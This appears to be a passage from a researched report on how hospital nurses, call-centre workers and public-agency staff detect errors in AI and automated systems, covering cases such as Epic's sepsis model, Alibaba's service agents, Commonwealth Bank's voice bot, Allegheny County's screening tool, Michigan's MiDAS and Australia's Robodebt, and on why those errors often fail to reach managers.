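Epic disputed the study. It released a revised model in 2022, but Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* reports that work on it began in February 2021, before the Michigan paper came out. The paper may therefore have influenced the revision, but it did not prompt it. The original model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Epic trained version 2 on cases that met Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients.

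In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Some of the researchers had worked on the 2021 study. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, with an AUC of 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for version 1 on the same patients. To compare sites fairly, the researchers set each site's alert threshold at the score that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

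| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out of the test because they fell ill in the first hour, before a blood count came back | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Each organisation does choose the score at which alerts appear, as Epic told Becker's, but the second row shows how hard that choice is. A hospital like Michigan would miss many cases at Emory's threshold of 37 that it would catch at 14, while Emory would get far more alerts at Michigan's threshold. A hospital has to test the model on its own patients to know which threshold it needs.

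Nurses will still see mostly false alarms. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues recommend suppressing repeat alerts, which reduces their number but does not make them more accurate. They also suggest team huddles or bedside checks by nurses to separate real cases from false alarms. Even with the improved model, staff would still have to do some of the work that the nurses did at Duke.

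Hospitals were slow to stop using the original model. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, used version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1. All four health systems in the 2026 test had used version 1 for their alerts until they switched. Michigan, whose researchers had criticised version 1 in 2021, switched in November 2024. The delay may be partly because hospitals come to depend on such a tool. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently and compare them, but the four health systems needed a working model for patient care.

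### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

As the last row of the table shows, the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by the end of the first hour, because Version 2 cannot give a reliable score that early without a blood count. The accuracy figures therefore cover only patients whom the model could score. Nurses in Thailand had found a similar gap a few years earlier in a tool that screened people with diabetes for eye disease.

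Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can eventually cause blindness. Google had developed a deep learning system that looks for this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. Over eight months, its researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the Thai provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports their findings.

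Lighting varied from clinic to clinic, and some photographs came out blurred or partly dark. The system classed many of these as ungradable because the blurred or dark area might hide a sign of disease. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, reports that 8% to 39% of images in Thailand were rejected, and that poor connections and disrupted workflows also caused problems. An experienced clinician who knew the local conditions could sometimes make allowances for a poor photograph, but the system's standard for image quality did not. The study's original protocol automatically referred patients with ungradable images to an eye specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes.

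An accuracy figure that covers only graded photographs would not show how many photographs the system rejects. Suppose a system rejects one in five photographs and grades 90% of the rest correctly. An executive would read that it is 90% accurate, but only 72 of every 100 patients would get a correct result.

The developer's own staff were in the clinic with the nurses, so the nurses did not have to send a report anywhere. Google then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside patients' medical records before deciding on a referral. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, says that this spared patients unnecessary travel and anxiety. The change did not improve the lighting in the clinics.

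Google was studying its own product and had a reason to present the results favorably, but it publicly reported a problem that a test of accuracy alone would have missed. Beede also reports that the product let nurses identify a positive result on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

A later trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, used the system at nine primary care sites in Thailand and found that it performed about as well as retina specialists. The trial's 7,651 patients did not include people whose eyes could not be photographed at all. The system's performance is consistent with the nurses' experience, since a system can match a specialist on clear photographs and still be unusable for a patient in a badly lit room.

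### Radiologists and unexplained results

Staff can easily tell that a rejected photograph is a failure, but it is harder to know what to do with a plausible result that disagrees with their own judgement and comes without an explanation. Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied this problem in three radiology departments at a large US hospital for their 2022 paper *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. The departments used AI tools to look for breast and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age.

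In all three departments, the tools often left radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer specialists consistently used the AI's results in their diagnoses. They had developed ways of questioning a result by relating it to what they knew and could see for themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI contributed little to their decisions.

A manager who counted how often staff ran the tools could have concluded that all three departments were using AI successfully. The departments differed in what their radiologists did after a result appeared, which researchers discovered by watching them work.

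Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) describe a more limited role for AI at a Danish hospital that treats acute strokes. Between 2019 and 2024, they spent about 60 hours observing clinical work, training and meetings between the collaborators as the hospital introduced Apollo, a commercial system that analyses brain scans. The hospital explored using Apollo to help staff prioritise patients and direct their attention while a scan was in progress, and did not treat it as an authority on the diagnosis. Staff who use AI this way have fewer occasions to weigh its diagnosis against their own, but a missed warning could still delay treatment.

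### What nurses asked for in Seoul

Nurses also know about problems that no AI system has been built to solve. Cheon and Lee (2026) studied this during three months at Mirae Hospital in Seoul, where they interviewed people, observed the wards and ran design workshops with hospital staff and union nurses. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour, published their study, *Nursing and artificial intelligence in the Republic of Korea*, in April 2026.

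The tools that succeeded there solved problems that people had already acknowledged, and staff had helped design them. Other tools failed because they were meant to predict behaviour that depends on people's choices, or because they needed laboratory conditions that a ward cannot provide. The Thai clinics could not provide those conditions either.

The study's most striking finding is that nobody developed certain kinds of automation that nurses had explicitly asked for and that would have made a large difference to their work. The money went instead to technically sophisticated projects that suited the hospital's prestige. Better communication alone would not have been enough, because the nurses had already said what they needed. Cheon and Lee want hospitals to change how they set priorities for technology and whose needs they treat as authoritative.

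They also report that AI adoption differs between unionized and non-unionized hospitals, and that union representation helps make AI serve workers. This is plausible because a union gives nurses a way to reach management without going through their supervisor. However, three months at one hospital is weak evidence of a general difference between hospitals, and union nurses took part in the research.

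American nurses describe a similar lack of influence. Wells and Park (2026) used focus groups to list the AI tools nurses encounter. Their report, *AI Comes for Nursing*, comes from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. It combines the nurses' experiences into a fictional nurse named Susan, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in one night. She had asked not to work that shift, but all week she could not find anyone able to override the scheduling system.

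The hospital chain HCA Healthcare developed a scheduling tool called Timpani with the software company Palantir, and about 130 of its 190 locations have adopted it since 2023. Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation in which six nurses complained about the tool. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida, requested 50 particular shifts over four months, and the software gave her different ones more than half the time. On some recent shifts, she was the only experienced nurse among five. She said the sickest patients had to wait while she helped the other nurses with milder cases.

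A schedule with five nurses on it looks fully staffed if nobody considers their experience. HCA replied that nursing leaders, not the software, make the final decisions. Both accounts could be accurate, since a leader may have the authority to change a schedule but rarely use it. Retzloff is also a union leader, and six nurses' complaints are too few to show how common the problem is across 130 locations. Journalists made the complaint public, and HCA's published reply does not mention any change to the tool.

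Advisory Board (2024) reports that in an earlier survey by a nurses' union, 40% of nurses whose workplace used automated systems to predict patients' outcomes and needs said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement. When nurses cannot change a score they disagree with, anyone who later analyses the scores will not see the disagreement.

### Mistakes in AI-written notes

Staff working with sepsis alerts and eye photographs could often tell that something was wrong. Problems are harder to notice with AI note-taking tools, which are among the most widely used kinds of AI in hospitals.

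Biro (2025) and other researchers at MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington, DC area, tested two popular commercial products on simulated consultations. Patel, who writes the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, reports that 70% of the notes in the study contained errors, with an average of 2.9 per note. The most common errors were omissions of things that came up in the consultation. The researchers concluded that hospitals must evaluate the errors to reduce the risk to patients.

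Omissions are harder to catch than false sentences because a clinician has to remember the conversation to notice that something is missing, and may have seen several more patients before checking the note. The researchers could find omissions because they knew what had been said in the simulated consultations. On a busy ward, the clinician and the manager may never find out that something was left out.

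Other researchers have found similar problems. In a study by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated cases. The AI notes scored lower on all ten measures of quality, including accuracy and usefulness, according to RT Magazine's *AI Scribe Tools Inferior to Human Clinician Notes*. TechTarget reports that the tools performed less consistently than clinicians when there was background noise or when speakers wore face masks or were not native English speakers. A hospital that tried a tool only in a quiet room would not discover this. An earlier study of five products found an average of three errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm, according to The Hospitalist.

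These studies all used simulations, so they do not show how many errors remain after a clinician corrects a real note, or how many patients are harmed. The products also change quickly, and those hospitals use now may be better than the ones in the MedStar study.

Hospital leaders, meanwhile, have focused a lot on time savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* reports on a study that followed the use of AI scribes at five US hospitals for more than two years. Clinicians who used them for over half their visits saved the most time. According to Patel, the average saving was 13 minutes a day. For a clinician with 20 patients, that is 39 seconds per patient, so spending 40 more seconds checking each note would use up the whole saving. Leaders who want clinicians to save time and also check every note carefully may not be able to get both.

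Anyone who signs an AI-written note may have to answer for errors in it. Researchers at Columbia University School of Nursing warn that nurses are legally responsible for verifying the AI-written notes they co-sign, according to *AI Charting Tools Show Racial Bias and Make Errors*. US regulators class the tools as administrative software rather than medical devices, which leaves more of the checking to hospitals and their staff. The Columbia researchers want vendors to disclose more about their products and hospitals to include nurses in decisions about the tools.

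Most of what is known about these errors comes from researchers, since hospitals record few AI incidents of any kind. Taylor and colleagues (2026) recommend that each organisation pilot a note-taking tool before introducing it, and review the notes to learn which errors are common there. Such a review would give leaders information that they cannot get from data on time savings, and that individual clinicians cannot easily collect.

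### Trust at a Canadian hospital

Communication between staff and managers seems to have worked better at a large academic hospital in Quebec, where Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 people between March and July 2021 for *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems*. They found that trust and open communication between senior management and frontline teams helped the hospital introduce AI. They also credit *boundary spanners*, people who move between groups and can explain each group's concerns to the others.

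At this hospital, the boundary spanners were often clinicians who also understood data and AI. Other clinicians trusted them to vouch for a tool, and senior managers listened to them. A clinician who was also a manager said this relationship reduced some conflicts over what AI should do. A sepsis nurse with a complaint would presumably find such a colleague easier to approach than an executive or a vendor.

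The interviews also brought up problems that would not appear in a vendor's presentation. Clinicians had to test new products on top of their normal work, and some said they had no time to waste on tools imposed by management or industry. One manager acknowledged that the hospital did not really consider clinicians' satisfaction or the quality of their work when it assessed the value of AI. Managers and clinicians wanted a body to coordinate the different departments, and one manager thought it could also screen out useless products before they reached the wards. Some managers clearly knew about these complaints, because they repeated them to the researchers. The hospital's leaders had also asked for independent advice on how to introduce AI, but the coordinating body did not yet exist.

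The evidence that trust helps staff to report failures is indirect. Only four of the hospital's 87 AI projects were in routine use, so staff had few opportunities to find failures in everyday work. The study does not trace any failure from a ward to a manager to a correction. The interviewees included nine senior or middle managers, seven clinicians, five technology providers and four patients. All the clinicians worked on innovation projects, which probably made them more favourable to AI and closer to management than a typical nurse.

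Boundary spanners, who carry messages between groups, can also have interests of their own and can decide which messages to pass on. Technology providers complained that some influential clinician-researchers opposed outside products because they were developing similar ones themselves. But clinicians and managers thought the hospital should value its own projects more because they came from needs on the ward.

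Most of the clinicians who helped introduce the tools were volunteers. The hospital did not pay them for this work or count it in their performance indicators, and several clinicians and managers said this discouraged others from taking part. If the volunteers became too busy with patients, the hospital would lose some of the people who connected its wards with its managers.

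## What do call-centre workers know that performance figures leave out?

Call centres usually record how long each conversation lasts, whether the customer gets in touch again and how some customers rate the service. Many also keep the full text of each conversation. Their managers have much better data on frontline work than most hospital executives do, and some of that data supports the leaders' view that AI helps their staff.

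The strongest such evidence is in *Generative AI at Work* by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), which covers 5,172 customer support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat. In 2020 and 2021, the company gave about 1,600 of the workers an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Workers could send, edit or ignore its suggestions.

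The budget was limited and only two trainers ran the introductory sessions, so people on the same team got the assistant in different months. The researchers compared the change in each worker's results after they got the assistant with the change among colleagues who didn't yet have it. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, accounts for lasting differences between workers and for events that affect everyone, such as tax season. Managers chose who went first, which could have skewed the results, but a small randomised pilot showed similar gains.

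Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more customer issues per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, and workers with the assistant and two months' experience did as well as those without it who had more than six months' experience. Customers were more polite and asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. The most skilled workers did not resolve significantly more issues per hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

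### What counts as a resolved issue

The number of issues resolved per hour depends on how many chats a worker handles and on the *resolution rate*, the share of chats that solve the customer's problem. Before the assistant arrived, workers handled about 2.4 chats an hour and resolved 82% of them:

2.4 × 0.82 ≈ 1.97 issues per hour

The assistant raised the number of chats by 0.37 an hour. If the resolution rate had stayed the same, the result would have been

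2.77 × 0.82 ≈ 2.27 issues per hour

This accounts for the whole 0.30 increase that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. The resolution rate rose by 1.3 percentage points, but that could have been chance. Workers mainly got through more chats, partly because *handling time*, the length of a conversation, fell by almost four minutes from an average of 43, and partly because they kept more chats open at once.

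The company benefited, since its staff helped more customers and solved at least as large a share of their problems. However, the 15% does not show how often the assistant was wrong. Suppose it suggests a wrong fix in one chat out of 20, and the worker notices each time and types the right one. All 20 chats can still count as resolved. On average, workers followed 38% of the suggestions. The rest may have been wrong, irrelevant or no better than what the worker was about to write, and a manager can't tell which from the percentage alone.

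The resolution rate is an estimate. The company's algorithm calculated it from the text of the chats and the customer's later contacts, then averaged it monthly for each worker. The algorithm might count a customer who gave up and never wrote again as a success. A bad suggestion about an unusual tax question would affect only a few of the hundreds of chats in a worker's monthly average.

Workers had little help if they noticed a recurring mistake. They received no training on the tool after the first three-hour session, and the vendor's product team was too small to support thousands of users. The vendor did train its model on their chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers. But a chat shows only what the worker finally wrote, not why they rejected a suggestion. The top performers also followed more suggestions over time, even though their results were slightly worse, so the vendor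 had fewer of their own solutions to learn from.

### Corrections at a Chinese power company

Interviews can fill in some of what these figures omit. Qin, Liu and colleagues spent a week at a power company's call centre in southern China and interviewed 13 of its staff for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025). The centre's AI assistant transcribed calls, filled in forms and tried to detect customers' emotions.

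The assistant often split phone numbers into pieces, so workers typed them in by hand. It confused words that sound alike and had trouble with strong accents and Cantonese. It filled in the customer's address and used it to choose the power supply unit, which affects who gets the job. A team leader with ten years' experience said there would be "many errors" if staff accepted the assistant's suggestions without checking them. The assistant's draft summaries needed so much trimming that he might have finished sooner by writing his own.

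Once a worker has corrected a form, it looks just like one that the AI assistant filled in correctly. The correction adds to the handling time, but so does a talkative customer, and a manager who sees only the total can't tell which caused the delay. If the assistant saves two minutes of typing and adds one minute of corrections, the manager sees a saving of one minute and has no reason to look for errors.

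One worker said that on calls longer than 30 minutes, the transcript might stop after the first 10 or 15 minutes. These calls were often long because the customer was upset or had many questions, so a manager reading the transcripts to find out why difficult calls went wrong could be missing the relevant part. The same worker said the emotion alerts were based on how loudly customers spoke and often flagged normal speech as a bad attitude. Most workers ignored the alerts.

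The staff still liked much of the tool. One said she needed the transcript to remember addresses, and when her headset failed, she continued the call by reading the customer's words on the screen.

The study covers one call centre, and six of the 13 interviewees had worked there for four months or less. The lead author and two co-authors work for the power company, although outside researchers collected and analysed the data. Nobody checked the interviews against the system's logs, so the interviews show what kinds of errors occur but not how many.

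### Two experiments at Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran a much larger test of AI on its shopping platform Taobao. In early 2024, it gave a random half of 5,940 fairly new customer service workers an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report that workers with access identified problems 8% faster, finished chats 1% faster and received slightly higher ratings. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, 38% on average, did not change, so the assistant does not seem to have solved more of their problems.

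Among the best-rated fifth of workers, using the assistant lowered ratings and led more customers to come back. These workers used it less than others did and were more sceptical about its suggestions in a survey. The tool did make their results worse, though a leader might have called their reluctance resistance to change. Their doubts about its suggestions may not explain why their results fell. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how these workers divided their time among several open chats, because they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly.

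The second experiment tested an AI agent that answered customers by itself while a worker supervised. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, analysed 680,676 chats by 647 workers in August 2024. The agent was allowed to handle only standard problems, which made up about 6% of the chats. Ratings for these fell by 0.41 points out of five. An executive who looked only at the average rating for all chats would have missed this drop. That average hardly changed, because the standard problems were so few and the supervising workers got slightly better ratings on the chats they still handled themselves.

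The researchers then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that workers handled from start to finish:

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of its chats | Change in length | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability, and a worker took over | 44% | +19% | No clear change |
| The software detected a frustrated or doubtful customer, and a worker took over | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |
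| A worker chose to take over before the software raised an alarm | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |

A company that measures success by chats completed without human help would count the chats in the last row as successes. The customers in those chats were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so the agent probably solved as many problems as a worker would have. But they rated the service almost a full point lower, and no alarm alerted a supervisor.

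Workers who stepped in on their own initiative often did so because they noticed early signs of frustration or a technical difficulty. Those chats went better than the ones where the software detected frustration, which it usually did late in the conversation. The comparison wasn't randomised, so workers may have picked chats that were easier to rescue. Workers who stepped in had also judged that the AI agent was failing. Alibaba's data did not classify these takeovers as technical or emotional, so Wang and colleagues had to read the chats to get an idea of the causes.

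Only 17% of chats received a rating, and one of the researchers works for Alibaba. AI agents have improved a lot since August 2024, so workers would probably have to take over from a current one less often. The company would still have to record their reasons for taking over if it wanted to learn from them.

The usual measures have different weaknesses:

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
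|---|---|---|
| Handling time | The length of a conversation | Whether the worker spent the time on the customer or on correcting the AI |
| Resolution rate | Conversations that the company scores as solved | Wrong suggestions that the worker caught |
| Repeat contact | Customers who return with the same problem | Customers who give up |
| Customer rating | The opinion of customers who respond | Everyone else's opinion, and errors that customers don't notice |
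| Adherence | Suggestions that workers follow | Why they rejected the others |

### The cost of reporting a bad suggestion

Much of the research on American call-centre workers comes from Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University and Sean O'Brady of McMaster University, who often work with a union, the Communications Workers of America (CWA). In 2023, CWA and the two universities surveyed nearly 3,000 of the union's call-centre members. Ameenah Salaam, the union's secretary-treasurer, described the results to US senators in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Most respondents said that tools giving automated feedback on their calls made their stress worse. Similar shares said the tools did not make work easier or improve customer service.

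CWA negotiates with employers over these tools, and Salaam's comments also asked for laws that would strengthen the union's position, so it has an interest in publicising complaints. It recruited members for a survey with the same two professors under the heading "Help Fight AI", which is likely to attract people who already dislike the technology. Salaam also reported that tools for finding product information or for training improved job satisfaction, a finding that is easier to trust because it does little for the union's case.

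Some feedback tools measure how closely a worker follows a script, and send live prompts to the worker and warnings to a manager. According to Salaam, workers say the scripts often recommend wrong solutions that may break company policy, and that they can be disciplined for following them. Ignoring a prompt may lower a worker's script score, and stopping to report it makes the call longer. Workers often lose least by giving the customer the right answer and not reporting the prompt, so the next worker gets the same one.

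Workers can also lose pay by reporting an AI's mistakes. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, managers estimated that bonuses tied to targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay. Managers also said that companies commonly raise the targets when too many people meet them, so workers may not be able to use the time AI saves to report its mistakes. Taobao paid its workers by the chat. They had about three chats open at once, and each lasted just under eight minutes, so a worker finished one roughly every two and a half minutes. Spending five minutes on a failure report would cost that worker the pay for about two chats.

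A worker who reports following a bad AI suggestion can also draw attention to their own mistake. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), O'Brady says that managers who want to dismiss someone can now search AI-made transcripts for every error, and that even top performers make errors.

Employers can use the same data less punitively. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* found that some employers used AI scores only for coaching, which let workers adopt the advice where it made sense. Others used the scores directly in performance evaluations, often without the context of the call. In *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, O'Brady and Doellgast (2021) found that unions could reduce emotional exhaustion by pressing for fair monitoring that helps workers improve. They did not test whether such monitoring leads workers to report more failures. O'Brady mentions a union contract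 that forbids keyword searches of calls, and workplaces in Germany and Italy where managers may monitor only teams. These rules would make it less risky to admit a mistake, though reporting it would still take time.

*The high costs of outsourcing* by O'Brady, Doellgast and Blatter links the time US telecommunications staff spent correcting outside vendors' mistakes to mistreatment by customers, exhaustion and absence from work. Having more say over decisions about customers seemed to help staff cope. Workers who correct an AI system all day may have a similar experience, but the study did not involve AI and so does not test this.

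### The voice bot at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. But staff told their union that calls were rising. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones.

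Both claims about the calls could be true. If weekly calls rose from 50,000 to 55,000 and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, staff would take 53,000 calls, which is 2,000 fewer than without the bot but 3,000 more than they used to take.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week was also a weak reason for cutting 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls a week per job, or roughly one every 50 minutes in a 38-hour week. Unless the calls were very long or many of the jobs were part-time, that drop would not free up 45 people.

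A bot is also likely to remove the shorter calls. The bank described its technology as "automating simple queries", and O'Brady argues that such systems leave workers with the complicated calls and the angrier customers. If 60 of every 100 calls take four minutes and the other 40 take 12, a bot that handles 30 of the short ones cuts the number of calls by 30% but the staff's total work by only 17%. Average handling time rises from 7.2 to 8.6 minutes, so workers appear slower even though they handle each type of call as quickly as before.

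The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because it says the bank repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes. In August, the bank reversed the cuts. It told HRD, in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the 45 employees choose between staying, moving to another job in the bank and leaving.

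The bank's statement to HRD does not mention whether calls rose or the bot worked badly. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that calls did increase, but the detailed account of overtime and team leaders on the phones comes from the union, which was trying to win a dispute with the bank. Still, the reversal supports the staff's main point that the bank needed the 45 people.

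If the union's account is right, some managers must also have known about the problem. Somebody approved the overtime, and team leaders were taking calls themselves. The bank could also have counted its calls. The people who decided on the cuts either did not have this information or gave it too little weight. It is unclear whether staff raised the matter with their managers first, but on record it went from workers to their union, and then to a tribunal and the press.

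O'Brady says that a union can pool its members' warnings about technology and give management better advice than one worker could. At Commonwealth Bank, the union did this after the bank had already announced the cuts, and it had a legal dispute to bring and 45 jobs to defend. Going through a union would be much less useful to the workers at the Chinese power company, whose broken-up phone numbers slow each call a little but do not threaten anyone's job.

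## What happened when public agency staff said an automated system was wrong?

Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts about a month after announcing them, but public agencies have sometimes taken years to act on complaints about an automated system. Four cases show what staff noticed, whom they told and what response they got: a tool that scores child-welfare calls in Pennsylvania, a fraud detection system in Michigan, the Robodebt scheme in Australia and the Horizon accounting system in British post offices.

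Robodebt and Horizon were not AI. Robodebt applied a simple calculation to people's pay, and Horizon was accounting software. The Michigan system also seems to have relied largely on fixed rules, so only the Pennsylvania tool is a model that learned from past cases. Robodebt and Horizon are still useful to study because public inquiries into them obtained internal emails and questioned the officials involved, which hardly anyone has done for an AI system.

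### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether a social worker should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses public records, such as earlier child-welfare cases and criminal history, to estimate how likely a child is to be taken into care or reported again. The worker sees a score from 1 to 20. If the score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

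Some of the scores were wrong because a technical fault made database queries return zeros for facts that were in the records. A family with a long history could therefore look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced.

Hotline workers did well when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the fault had lowered the score, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been lowered, compared with 15% of the others in that range, so the hotline workers had good reason to send them. Hotline workers were less successful when the score was too high. They sent for investigation 66% of all calls labelled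 mandatory, and 57% of those that should not have had the label.

These figures don't show that the workers knew a score was wrong, because someone who read the file carefully and gave the score little weight would produce much the same pattern. The workers had done the job before the tool existed, and they could still open the original records, which had the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, which implies that the workers didn't detect it.

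The workers therefore prevented many of the fault's effects but, as far as the study shows, did not report the fault itself. Their supervisors were not well placed to notice it either. They agreed to close about 34 of every 100 mandatory calls and about 43 of every 100 calls labelled mandatory by mistake, but they could not have compared the two without knowing which labels were mistaken. The researchers do not identify who discovered the fault. They praise the county for disclosing it, which they say few organisations do.

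Two studies from 2022 examined how the county's hotline workers used the tool. Anna Kawakami and others observed and interviewed workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Workers relied on the score less when they knew something about a family that the model left out. They also knew that the model estimated long-term risk, while they often had to judge whether a child was safe now. They felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool, which could discourage them from disagreeing with it openly. Some of the same researchers later interviewed the agency leaders about their staff's objections.

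In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared four years of workers' decisions with those that the score alone would have produced. The county's investigation rate was 9 percentage points higher for calls about Black children than for calls about white children. Under the score alone, the gap would have been 20 points, though this figure is hypothetical because the county never used the tool that way. The comparison suggests that workers were correcting for a weakness in the model as well as for a temporary fault. A leader who saw only the overrides might have taken them for resistance.

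The county introduced a second version of the model in late 2018. It was still using the tool in January 2023, when the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against parents with disabilities.

### Fraud findings without staff in Michigan

Allegheny's workers could correct for a bad score because a person still made every decision. Michigan's unemployment agency removed human decisions from many of its fraud cases. In October 2013, it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. The system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't give a satisfactory answer within about ten days, the software could decide that they had committed fraud. The agency then demanded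 the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

The state later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made on its own and concluded that 93% were wrong, which is the source of the common claim that MiDAS was over 90% wrong. A fuller review in 2017 found errors in 85% of 40,195 automatic findings and in 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. These percentages cover only fraud findings, not every claim the agency handled. Staff may have dealt with different kinds of cases, so their involvement did not necessarily cause the lower error rate. Even if it did, they still let through a great many mistakes.

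By several accounts, the agency cut about a third of its staff around the time it launched MiDAS, which left fewer people to notice errors or hear complaints. Some employees may have warned their managers, but the people who exposed the problem were mainly claimants, their lawyers and the judges who heard their appeals. An appeal, like an override, corrects one case, and the agency could lose many appeals without asking why. Claimants filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015, and the agency stopped making automatic fraud findings that August, 22 months after the launch.

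The errors also brought in money. The fund that received the agency's penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. A manager looking at that total could easily have believed MiDAS was catching more fraud.

### Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt

In Australia, staff told their superiors exactly what was wrong with Robodebt, which the Department of Human Services (DHS) ran to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme lasted from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's introduction to its inquiry into the officials involved.

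Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but DHS used the tax office's annual pay figures. It divided a person's pay evenly across the period, a method known as *income averaging*. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their annual pay is A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150, the apparent overpayment is

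13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$5,525

and the person owes none of it.

Before Robodebt, compliance officers treated such a discrepancy as a reason to look more closely. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. Under Robodebt, DHS could demand repayment based on the average unless the recipient proved it wrong.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, saw that the new process did not collect the information needed to calculate a debt properly. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk. She warned that staff had to ignore evidence that a person owed nothing, and that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). She then took her concerns to her director and assistant director.

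In January 2017, after weeks of critical news coverage, the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff by email that the way DHS assessed income and calculated debts had not changed. Taylor thought others were misleading Campbell and wrote to tell her that there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months". The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that Campbell failed to engage with these concerns, according to a summary of its report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023). Taylor retired in mid-2017, and The Canberra Times reports that she considered the public service callously indifferent to the people it served.

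Senior officials already knew about the change, although Taylor thought they did not. DHS's own analysis in 2014 had shown that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. That same year, a lawyer at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits law, advised that such debts might not be consistent with that law. DHS responded by removing the references to averaging from its brief to the minister. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

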